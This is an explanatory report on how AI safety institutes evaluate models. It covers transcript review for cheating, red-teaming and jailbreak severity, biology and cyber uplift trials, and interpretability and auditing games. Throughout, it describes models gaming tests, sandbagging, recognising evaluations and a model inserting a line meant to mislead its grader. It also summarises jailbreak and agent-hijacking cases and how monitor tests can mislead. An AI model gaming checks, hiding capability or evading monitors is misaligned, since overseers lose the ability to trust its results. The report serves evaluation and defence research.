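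CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, so it gave each one to several language models, according to its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). The models also received a list of known ways to cheat, examples of what to flag and what to ignore, and the intended solution. Each model rated its confidence from 1 to 10 and identified the relevant messages, and CAISI counted cases with an average score of at least 5. People then checked every reported case of successful cheating.

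Successful cheating was rare on most tests. CAISI found it in 0.3% of Cybench logs and 4.8% of CVE-Bench logs. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to repair real software, agents looked up later versions of the code in 0.1% of logs and gamed the tests in 0.2%. These are lower bounds, since the reviewers may have missed cases. Failed attempts were much more common. CAISI reports that every model in its analysis of guessing tried to guess a Cybench answer on at least one task, and none succeeded.

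The averages make test-gaming look more evenly spread than it was. On SWE-bench Verified, all the cases came from one model, o4-mini, which gamed five of the 498 tasks it attempted (1%). On CVE-Bench, several models found the same loopholes in particular tasks. CVE-Bench had only 15 tasks, so one faulty task could shift a model's score by almost seven percentage points.

The centre changed its tests in response. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, coding tests now run offline, and agents in cyber tests can install software packages and visit only approved sites. The centre also rewrote its instructions, including a rule that forbade agents to look up further information about a flaw. Human researchers would normally download the source code to study a flaw, so the new rule lets agents do the same. Rules that are too strict can also distort results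 by making a model look less capable than it is.

### Why someone has to read the transcripts

Casual checks can easily miss cheating. If 0.3% of transcripts contain successful cheating, someone who reads 50 at random has about an 86% chance of seeing none. Asking the model isn't reliable either. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AISI, found that models described their attempted cheating as wrong less than half the time when asked, and often hadn't mentioned it in their written reasoning. All five models tried to cheat, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI says it manually reviews transcripts for all the capability evaluations it publishes and knows of no undetected cheating in its results, which is reassuring, but reviewers could still have missed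 some.

Transcripts can also show that a score is too low. In a hacking test that Dubois and colleagues describe, models did worse than expected. The team read a sample of the weak attempts and found agents declining key steps as "too dangerous" or giving up halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" caught only some of these refusals, because models phrased them in many ways. The team then built an AI reviewer that sorted whole transcripts into four groups, ranging from honest attempts to persistent refusals.

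A skilled reader knows which transcripts to open first. Dubois and colleagues, who include staff from the UK institute, the US centre, METR and RAND, suggest sampling from passes and failures alike, and looking closely at:

- successes that took suspiciously few steps, which may be shortcuts;
- attempts that ended near a limit on tokens or messages;
- models that solved hard tasks and failed easy ones.

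The reader also has to test the AI reviewer by labelling a sample of transcripts by hand, preferably without seeing the reviewer's verdicts. The sample has to include transcripts the reviewer didn't flag, because the flagged ones can reveal only its false alarms, not the cases it missed. This work takes knowledge of the subject as well as of statistics, since the reader has to be able to tell a clever hack from an unintended one.

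How evaluators score cheating can affect a result more than their statistical methods do. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks at a 50% chance of success. Its usual method, which counts cheating as failure, gave an estimate of 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40). Discarding the attempts that involved cheating raised the estimate to 71 hours (13 to 11,400). Counting them as successes, as an evaluator who hadn't looked for cheating would have done, raised it to more than 270 hours. METR concluded that none of these figures was a robust measurement.

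### Do published evaluations meet this standard?

Most published AI evaluations don't report how uncertain their results are, judging by the reviews so far. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts examine 445 benchmarks from leading conferences, most of them recent, and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Just over half offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what its authors said it did. In a smaller review of studies that tested AI hiring tools for fairness, *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) found that 21 of 28 sets of results were single figures with no measure of variability.

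These reviews cover research papers, so they are only indirect evidence about government institutes, but they describe the benchmarks that institutes often borrow and the habits that new recruits may bring. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes a preliminary review of public disclosures about leading models, in which there seemed to be a wide gap between what evaluators report and what readers need. The paper proposes a reporting template that includes basic facts such as the number of independent trials, the number of successes and the number of attempts per prompt, all of which a laboratory already has when it runs the test.

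Official guidance is recent and still incomplete. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft guide from the US centre, CAISI, dates from January 2026 and describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". The international network's guide, published in July 2026, tells evaluators to report uncertainty, calculate how many test items they need and read transcripts, but interpreting results is outside its scope. An outside evaluator who followed every step would still need someone who could judge what the resulting score was evidence of.

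## Red-teaming and specialist knowledge

Evaluators need two easily confused skills to find out whether a model could help someone do harm. Attack skill is the ability to get a model to do what its developer has tried to prevent. Field knowledge is an understanding of the area where the harm would occur, such as network security, virology, chemistry or persuasion.

Skilled attackers know how models and the filters around them react to unusual inputs, and can tell a lucky success from a method that works every time. They most want to find a universal jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the UK misuse red team's work, Davies describes this as a "recipe" for getting harmful and accurate information out of a model over many exchanges. Attackers can tell when the model has answered, but they need a specialist to judge whether the answer is accurate.

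### Why each skill fails without the other

On 12 June 2026 the US government put export controls on two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their technique got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

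According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic examined the report and found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The safeguard had failed, but by this account an attacker would have gained almost nothing. Anthropic had trained a new filter against the technique by the time the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

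Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but comparing the output with what weaker models can do is still the right test. Someone who knew only about jailbreaking would struggle to judge how useful the vulnerabilities would be to an attacker.

Field knowledge without attack skill leads to the opposite mistake. A virologist who asks a model for help with something dangerous and gets a refusal may report that the model is harmless, when a competent attacker would have had an answer within the hour. The US centre came close to a similar error in July 2025, while testing ChatGPT Agent, a product that lets a model operate a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the centre's testers found two software vulnerabilities and at first thought that attackers couldn't exploit them because of other protections. The testers then combined the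 vulnerabilities with a technique for hijacking AI agents. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. A team that knew only conventional cyber security might well have stopped after concluding that the vulnerabilities couldn't be exploited.

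Anthropic and several partners have been drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks that scores the two kinds of expertise separately. Each jailbreak gets a level from 0 to 4, based on four scores. "Capability gain" is how far the output takes an attacker beyond existing tools, and "ease of weaponization" is how little skill with language models a person needs to turn the technique into a working attack. The other two are how many different tasks the technique works on and how easily someone could find it. Scoring stops if the capability gain is zero.

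A jailbreak's score should also depend on when it is found. Anthropic imagines one that leads a model to Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. The finding would have been serious then, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Without an agreed scale, people argue about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covers a hacker who claimed to have jailbroken the model soon after its launch. Anthropic denied the claim.

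### Two teams at the UK institute

The UK's AI Security Institute hires for red-teaming and specialist knowledge separately. In the advertisement for its misuse red team, it asks for hands-on research experience with large language models, publications and clean code. It lists experience of red-teaming "against any kind of system" only as an extra, and doesn't ask for a background in biology or chemistry. Recruits might build automated attack methods, study how attackers could plant hidden behaviours through training data, or create a benchmark for detecting misuse spread over many conversations.

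The institute evidently expects recruits to learn the speciality on the job, as it does with its security engineers. The red team still needs other people to judge how dangerous a model's answers are.

The AI Security Institute's biology and chemistry specialists work in its chem-bio team. The advertisement for *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio*, which closed in September 2026, lists the team's members as machine-learning researchers and engineers, software engineers, virologists, bacteriologists, behavioural scientists, biosecurity experts, policy specialists and generalists. The virologist should have a relevant doctorate or equivalent practical experience. Part of the job is to spot which of a model's outputs are "scientifically meaningful versus merely plausible-sounding".

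That distinction is hard for anyone outside the field, because language models write fluently whether or not they are right. A laboratory protocol can look complete and still contain a step that would never work. The virologist also has to reason about tacit knowledge, the know-how people pick up by doing a task and can't easily write down. The institute wants someone who can argue with the engineers about how to design a test, but the virologist doesn't have to be a machine-learning researcher.

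Behavioural scientists study what people manage to do with a model's help. The AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, advertised for one to design and run such studies within its chem-bio team. Behavioural scientists' training matters even more for persuasion, because the harm is a change in someone's beliefs, which evaluators can measure only by running experiments on people.

In 2025, a team of red-teamers and biosecurity specialists tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. From May until the release of GPT-5 in August, the team repeatedly attacked prototypes and OpenAI strengthened them in response, with meetings about once a week.

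### Uplift studies

A beginner may be unable to use a model's answer even when a specialist confirms that it is correct. Uplift studies test this by comparing people who have the model with people who don't.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public study of this kind in a physical biology laboratory, a randomised trial. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety filters. All participants had the same four hours of training in using language models but received no instructions for the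 laboratory work.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The models seemed to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with models also got further through the steps of most tasks. Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks and estimated that a model raises the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

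A trial like this takes skills that neither a red-teamer nor a virologist is likely to have:

- Trial design. The team registered its main measure before the trial began and its analysis plan before anyone knew the results by group.
- Randomisation and blinding. An independent statistician assigned the groups. Participants worked under pseudonyms such as "Wise Wolf", and two couriers collected the samples so that the people judging them couldn't tell which group they came from.
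- Laboratory supervision. Staff had to keep beginners safe in a laboratory with biological hazards without teaching them how to do the tasks.
- Network engineering. The internet group's devices had to block every known AI tool, including the AI summaries in search engines.
- Ethics and security review. An independent board approved the protocol, and advisers on biosecurity, virology and national security decided whether the results were safe to publish.

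Even so, the team underestimated how hard the tasks were. It had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks. Outside experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%, also far too high. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so its main result can't rule out a fairly large effect. A bigger pilot might have revealed the problem. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory using staff who had never worked in a wet laboratory, reports that such studies are hard to do well and can take months to plan and run.

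Studies that use written or computer-based tasks are easier to run and have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered written questions over two months, and 47 with scientific training and programming experience did longer coding tasks. Novices with a model were roughly four times as accurate as those without. The UK institute found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable protocol for recreating a virus when they had a model, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*.

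Part of the gap is surely that writing a protocol is easier than carrying it out. But the institute reports from its internal studies that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, so not all the laboratory evidence is consistent with the trial by Hong and colleagues.

Uplift studies in cyber security need the same kind of design in a different laboratory. The UK institute commissioned one from RAND, with 157 participants. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effects were mostly insignificant. On the easiest of three simulated attacks, AI access raised completion by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Hardly anyone completed the two harder attacks, with or without a model.

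Half of the participants with AI access encountered refusals, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-up requests. The trial therefore measured the models' safeguards as well as their ability. Someone skilled at bypassing safeguards might have obtained more help from the same models.

Both trials also show that such evidence goes out of date quickly. Hong and colleagues published six months after their last session, and the RAND trial ended in January 2026 and was published in May. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by December, two newer OpenAI models had beaten the hardest simulated network the UK institute had built. A null result from 2025 is weak evidence about what a novice could do with those models.

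### Employing specialists or borrowing them

The UK institute employs most of the biology and chemistry specialists it needs, while the US centre borrows many of its specialists through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which it has chaired since November 2024.

The official list NIST presented in March 2026 has five other members, including the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health. TRAINS has grown since it began. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, a page updated in May 2026, reports participants from more than ten agencies but does not name the additions. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024) announced that it was one of ten Energy Department national laboratories among the founding members.

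Borrowing staff from other agencies gives the US centre access to specialists it could never hire in useful numbers. Nuclear weapons specialists, for example, work for the Energy Department, in secure buildings and with equipment that a small centre couldn't reproduce. Much of what they know is also secret. Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* reports that the centre's May 2026 agreements with the three companies let staff from other agencies take part in evaluations through TRAINS and allow testing in classified settings.

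Borrowed specialists have another employer, whose work will usually come first. The official list names agencies but gives no staff numbers, so outsiders can't tell whether an agency lends a full team or one person for an occasional meeting. The UK's virologist, by contrast, sits beside the people who build the tests and can point out a bad question before anyone runs it. Such daily contact is hard to arrange between agencies and matters most when testers have only a few weeks with a new model.

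Both institutes employ some experts and borrow others. The US centre had its own experts in cyber security and agent security test ChatGPT Agent, while the UK institute hired RAND for its skill at running trials. It makes sense for an institute to employ experts in the fields it tests constantly and to borrow them for rare or highly secret work. Even when it borrows experts, it needs someone on staff who knows enough about the field to ask the right question and notice a poor answer.

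### The rising cost of breaking a safeguard

Safeguards against some kinds of misuse have become much harder to break. Davies measures this by how long his team needs to find an attack. The team needed about ten minutes for one model, using an attack that was already public, and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The AISI *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes this as a 40-fold increase in the expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse. According to both sources, the institute had still broken every system it had tested.

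The increase doesn't apply to every kind of harm. Davies describes one model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. The latest models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to five hours to break. Open-weight models had improved far less, because an attacker who has the weights can remove the safeguards.

Davies attributes the progress mainly to companies' targeted spending, for example on separate filters, and says more capable models are only slightly harder to break. If so, a new model won't necessarily be safer than the last one, and evaluators have to test each release.

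Later results are harder to compare because testers used different measures and looked at different harms. In 2026 the UK institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on all the malicious cyber requests in its test, The Decoder reports. In July, FAR.AI, a research organisation, tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated what it would cost an attacker to break each one reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. On OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI. That is a large improvement, but a refusal rate on a fixed set of attacks doesn't show how long a skilled person would need to find a new one.

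### When a red team finds nothing

Suppose two red-teamers spend two weeks trying to get past a model's safeguards against biological misuse and fail. A short summary of their work would probably leave out facts needed to judge whether this result is evidence of safety.

A red team's failure to break a safeguard is stronger evidence that the safeguard works if the team is skilled. For example, two people might work for two weeks, 160 hours in total, without breaking a new safeguard. If they recently broke a comparable system in seven hours, they have now spent more than 20 times as long, and the new safeguard is probably much stronger. If their last success took them a month, two weeks of failure means very little. An institute can also check the team's skill by giving it a system with a flaw that only the organisers know about. If the team misses that flaw, it may have missed flaws in the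 new safeguard too.

Two weeks of red-teaming could also mean anything from a few afternoons of work to round-the-clock automated attacks. As with a failed capability test, the report has to state the budget, which here includes the hours worked. It should also describe partial successes, because a team that had found several narrow jailbreaks by the last day may have been close to a universal one.

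The meaning of a red team's result depends on the access the team had. During the 2025 tests, OpenAI gave the UK institute prototypes of its safeguards, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off the system that bans accounts. If a team with all these advantages failed to get past the safeguards, that would be fairly strong evidence that the safeguards are robust, since real attackers have none of them. If the team had only an ordinary account and lost it on the second day, its failure would show mainly that the bans work.

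A successful attack by testers with special access can also exaggerate the danger. By the end of the 2025 tests, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready.

The tested version also has to match the released one. After the UK institute broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, and the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. A result can also go out of date when someone invents a new attack. In February 2026 the institute published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A team that found nothing in January might have succeeded in March using this method.

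If the two red-teamers had a strong recent record, full access and the release version of the model, their failure to find anything would be good evidence that a lone amateur would also fail, but much weaker evidence that a hostile state would. Without those details, the fact that a team spent two weeks and found nothing supports hardly any conclusion about safety.

### Automated attacks and human red-teamers

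Automated attacks can try far more variations than people can, and some people expect them to replace human red-teamers. Boundary Point Jailbreaking is evidence for that view because it broke systems that were among the hardest targets for human experts. Anthropic says US and UK government testers built an automated system that improved attacks step by step and turned a weak jailbreak into a universal one. Companies now automate attacks on a large scale. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on a single A100 chip to search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, and planned to keep running automated attacks after release.

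People are still involved in most of these examples. The government testers' system began with an existing jailbreak, and the UK institute found its attacks on OpenAI's monitors through both manual and automated work. The US centre used ChatGPT Agent to help look for the product's own vulnerabilities, but the centre's experts worked out how to combine them with an agent hijacking. In June 2026, Anthropic launched a programme for outside researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5, which suggests that its own automated search doesn't find everything.

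Automation works best when a computer can score each attempt, for instance by checking whether a filter blocked the request. It helps less with deciding which harms to test or judging whether a technically successful jailbreak gives an attacker anything useful, as the dispute over Fable 5 showed. So far, automation seems to be changing the red-teamer's job more than removing it. The first project listed in the UK misuse team's job advertisement is to design, build and evaluate automated attacks, which takes more machine-learning skill than writing prompts by hand.

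The way people set up the automation can also distort the results. In November 2026 the UK institute published a case study on testing monitors, the systems that watch AI agents for bad behaviour. It found that these tests can mislead because of the attack policy, the strategy that the simulated attacker follows. With a poorly chosen policy, an automated system could run thousands of attacks that all fail, which would make a weak monitor look reliable.

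## Interpretability

Interpretability is the skill of explaining or predicting a model's behaviour from the calculations inside it. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which carry information from one layer of its network to the next. An interpretability researcher records activations, looks for patterns that represent a meaningful concept, such as being tested, and checks whether those patterns affect what the model does.

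Behavioural tests show what a model does in the situations the tester thought of, but not why. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which is useful evidence, but a model can leave things out. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to add optional labels to their code more often when a prompt looked like a test. When they removed every detectable mention of tests from the main model's reasoning, it still added the labels about 7 percentage points more often for test-like prompts. In a smaller model, the gap was about 65 points.

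Anthropic found a similar omission while auditing Claude Mythos Preview. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a training task in which the model had to avoid macros (a kind of programming shortcut). The model used one anyway and added a line to the program stating that it had not. Nothing in its written output explained the line. A tool that translates activations into English suggested that the model was thinking about a grader and meant the line to mislead it.

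### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a simple formula that turns activations into a score for one property, such as dishonesty. Researchers build one from examples with known labels. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, told models to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest character, recorded the activations and fitted a probe to tell the two apart. They could then run the probe on new answers and see where the score rose. Probes take little compute, but each one measures only the property its builder chose, and a probe for dishonesty may instead detect something that tended to accompany dishonesty in the examples.

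Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder without deciding in advance what to look for. It is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of "features" and approximates each activation using only a few of them. A researcher, or another language model, then looks at the passages that activate a feature most strongly and gives it a label, such as "hedging" or "programming errors". The labels can be wrong, and the dictionary may lack the concept the researcher most needs.

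The tool in the Mythos example is a newer design called a natural language autoencoder. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description. The descriptions are easy to read but often include invented details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for recurring themes and confirming them by other means. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model had inferred the user was really a Russian speaker. A beginner could have read those descriptions, but it took a researcher to know to search the training data next, where the team found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the answers.

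### What the UK institute asks for

UK AISI's Model Transparency team studies whether tests and monitoring will stay reliable as models become harder to read. The team's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advertisement, which closed on 7 June 2026, separates requirements from experience that is only "useful signal".

| | Research scientists | Research engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Required | Hands-on research with language models; code for machine-learning experiments; clear research proposals; good judgement about what to study; finding flaws in safety claims | Building systems that support machine-learning research; production-quality Python; work with language models at scale; understanding what researchers need |
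| Useful signal | Interpretability or other white-box methods; alignment evaluations or transparency research; knowledge of the alignment literature; mentoring or training in AI safety | Interpretability tools at scale; very large models (about 100 billion parameters or more); automating work with AI agents; open-source contributions; skilled use of AI coding tools |

All applicants also need a record of relevant work and the ability to supervise AI agents while checking the quality of what they produce.

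Interpretability experience is therefore optional, even though the listed projects include using probes and sparse autoencoders to find misalignment that behaviour doesn't reveal. As with security engineers and red-teamers, AISI seems to expect recruits to learn the methods on the job. It is stricter about critical reading, since the team also reviews companies' risk assessments before they release models.

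### The case for employing such people

The argument for having interpretability researchers in a government institute rests on four premises:

1. Models can recognise when someone is testing them.
2. A model that recognises a test may behave differently, so the result may mislead.
3. Evidence from inside the model can correct the result.
4. Governments will have enough access to collect that evidence.

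If any of these is false, the institute would do better to spend the money on other testers.

### Models that recognise tests

There is good evidence that models can recognise tests. According to *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), Needham and colleagues showed in 2025 that leading models distinguish records of tests from records of real use much better than chance. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe could separate test prompts from real-use prompts in all six models examined. Given one prompt of each kind, the probe would pick out the test more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

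A model that can answer the question "is this a test?" may not think of it unprompted. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 10% to 15% of behavioural audits, up from 1% to 3% for earlier models. But *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no such remarks from most of the open-weight models it surveyed.

Better tests can also make it harder for models to recognize that they are being tested. AISI built a scaffold that imitates how a company uses a coding agent internally, and none of the models it tested could reliably tell the resulting runs from real use. This work required engineering skill and knowledge of how companies work, but not interpretability skills.

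### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The evidence on whether recognition changes behaviour is more mixed. According to Bharadwaj, work by AISI and the interpretability company Goodfire found that newer open-weight models mention tests more often and that this makes them look safer than they are. Anthropic's researchers damped internal features linked to fake or suspicious content in Sonnet 4.5. The model then mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more, according to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI.

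*Verbalised evaluation awareness in language models* found that editing a model's reasoning to add or remove a remark about being tested had only small effects on the answers it went on to give. The study tested eight open-weight models, and closed models may differ. It also covered only awareness that models put into words. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an earlier study in which the same kind of edit did change how often models acted covertly. It also cites work that changed awareness through models' activations, where the size and direction of the effect varied between models.

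An evaluator therefore can't apply a standard correction to every score. In at least one case, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

### What internal evidence can correct

Internal evidence can at least show which tests are suspect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their tool to Claude Opus 4.6 on 16 evaluations, sampling 50 tokens from each response. They counted a response as aware if the tool's description of any of those tokens referred to a test. On ordinary coding work, the tool flagged 2 of 50 conversations (4%), both about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of responses on ten of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in words.

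These percentages don't measure how strongly the model believed it was being tested. On an evaluation about blackmail, the tool flagged fewer responses than could be identified from the model's written remarks, probably because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response. The tool is more useful for comparing versions of a test. When the team rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, measured awareness fell or stayed the same on each.

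To correct a test result, an evaluator has to find out what the model would have done in real use, as well as detect that it knows it is being tested. Hua and colleagues did this in 2025 with a model they had trained to behave differently in tests. When they adjusted its activations during a test, it behaved as it did with real users. They could confirm this because they had built the model themselves, but an evaluator with a new commercial model has no known answer to check against. Researchers have therefore tried to measure how well people detect problems by using auditing games, in which one team builds models with a hidden problem and another team has to find it.

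### The game with a hidden objective

In March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published the first well-known game of this kind. They trained a version of Claude to seek high scores from reward models, the automated graders that companies use in training, at the expense of what users wanted. They taught it that these graders have 52 biases, all invented, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. Finally, they trained it not to reveal its objective when asked.

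Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that the three teams with the model's weights and samples of its training data all found it. The fourth, which could only send prompts and read the answers, failed despite extensive efforts. Successful methods included sparse autoencoders and getting the model to write the user's next message, where it was less guarded.

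The three winning teams had the training data as well as the weights, so the result can't show which of them mattered, though people often cite it as a success for interpretability. Later experiments replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can play the same game many times. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that a single agent solved the game 13% of the time, and a system that combined many agents' findings did so 42% of the time. Both interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning.

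Fraser-Taliente and colleagues separated the effect of interpretability tools from that of training data more cleanly in 2026. Sparse autoencoders trained on general text did not reliably help the agents, with or without the training data. Agents with the newer natural language tool sometimes found the cause without any training data, which agents with earlier tools had not done reliably. But agents that could search just the first stage of the training data often found the cause almost immediately, and the new tool did not improve their results. A government tester is unlikely to get a company's training data, so the result without it is more relevant.

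### The game with deliberate underperformance

The UK institute's own game, which Taylor and colleagues ran with FAR.AI and Anthropic and published in December 2025, went badly for the investigators. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. It trained two to sandbag, which means doing worse than they could on some tests. It didn't train the other three to sandbag, but gave some of them odd habits as distractions. A blue team of similar size had to identify which models were sandbagging and on which tests. In a trial game with simpler models and 40 person-hours, the blue team had done fairly well, identifying one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagging none of the others.

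In the first phase of the main game, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, but could not train the models. It classified one model out of five correctly. It accused all three honest models and missed one of the sandbaggers, which it said was the only model fit to deploy. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models, and it classified two correctly. Someone guessing at random would expect to get two or three right.

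The probes had picked up signs of deception in the sandbagger that the team failed to identify, but the team didn't trust them enough to say so. It had some reason for doubt, because the probes also reacted to harmless habits such as double negatives. After the game, the researchers tried sparse autoencoders, which showed some suspicious features in the sandbaggers. But the strongest feature in an ordinary model during the tests was about refusing unethical requests, even though the model hadn't refused anything, so an investigator could easily have accused that model too.

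Extra training was the most effective method. The team trained a model on one correct worked answer from a test, then ran the test again. The sandbagger that had fooled them in the first phase scored much higher, which exposed it. The team ran out of time to try the method on the hacking tasks where the other sandbagger underperformed, but later analysis found that it would have raised that model's score by about 35 percentage points. The method also raised some honest models' scores, in one case by 10 points on a set of science questions, so it is better at bringing out a model's full ability than at proving that the model was hiding it.

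Bad assumptions hindered the blue team as much as weak tools did. One honest model was a copy of a small model that the red team had padded to look larger, so the blue team expected it to perform better and found its ordinary mistakes suspicious.

The result is only a rough guide because it comes from one blue team and five models. The red team built the sandbagging into the models directly, and a model that began sandbagging without this intervention might be easier or harder to catch. Still, access to the weights helped mainly because it let the blue team retrain the models, which is part of elicitation, a skill an institute needs anyway.

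### Results since then

Evaluators can audit a model well without looking inside it if it isn't trying to hide. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a January 2026 test of Anthropic's usual audit on three models trained to sabotage the company's work and two harmless ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts for a human researcher, who identified all five models correctly within two hours. The automated reports alone exposed only one saboteur. The summaries left out clear evidence against the other two, which the researcher found by reading the most suspicious transcripts.

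*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared tools on a larger scale, using 56 models with hidden behaviours that they had been trained not to admit. An AI agent investigated each model and could make ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation. The best tools, all black-box, used a second language model to write many varied prompts and raised success to between 52% and 58%. White-box tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for the easiest group of models, but slightly lowered it for models trained more thoroughly to conceal their behaviours.

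Part of the problem was how the agent used the tools. One hidden behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of competitive programming problems, a clue that a skilled person might have followed, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The agent was also a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so the results are weak evidence about what an expert could do with the same tools.

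So far, internal evidence is good for detecting when a model recognises a test without saying so, and for deciding where to look next. It has not reliably outperformed well-designed black-box methods at finding hidden behaviour, and evaluators can't yet use it to certify that a model is honest. The field is moving fast, and the natural language tool appeared only in May 2026, so an institute should revisit this judgement at least once a year.

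### Access for outside testers

Outside testers often can't use these methods on the newest models. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) find that companies often give outside testers only black-box access, little technical information and too little time. The UK institute and Apollo Research each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

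The code also calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, so Charnock and colleagues propose three levels: black-box, "grey-box" and white-box. Testers with grey-box access get a limited view of the model's internals.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Methods this would allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Prompts and outputs, sometimes with written reasoning and with safety filters off | Minimal | Behavioural tests, reading the reasoning |
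| AL2, grey-box | Some activations and output probabilities; further training on the tester's own data | Substantial | Simple probes, retraining on a worked answer |
| AL3, white-box | Full activations and gradients (signals used in training); any kind of further training | Comprehensive | The full range of interpretability tools |

Further training worked best in the sandbagging game, and it needs only the middle level of access, so the company doesn't have to hand over the weights. A government that can't get full access should therefore make further training its first request.

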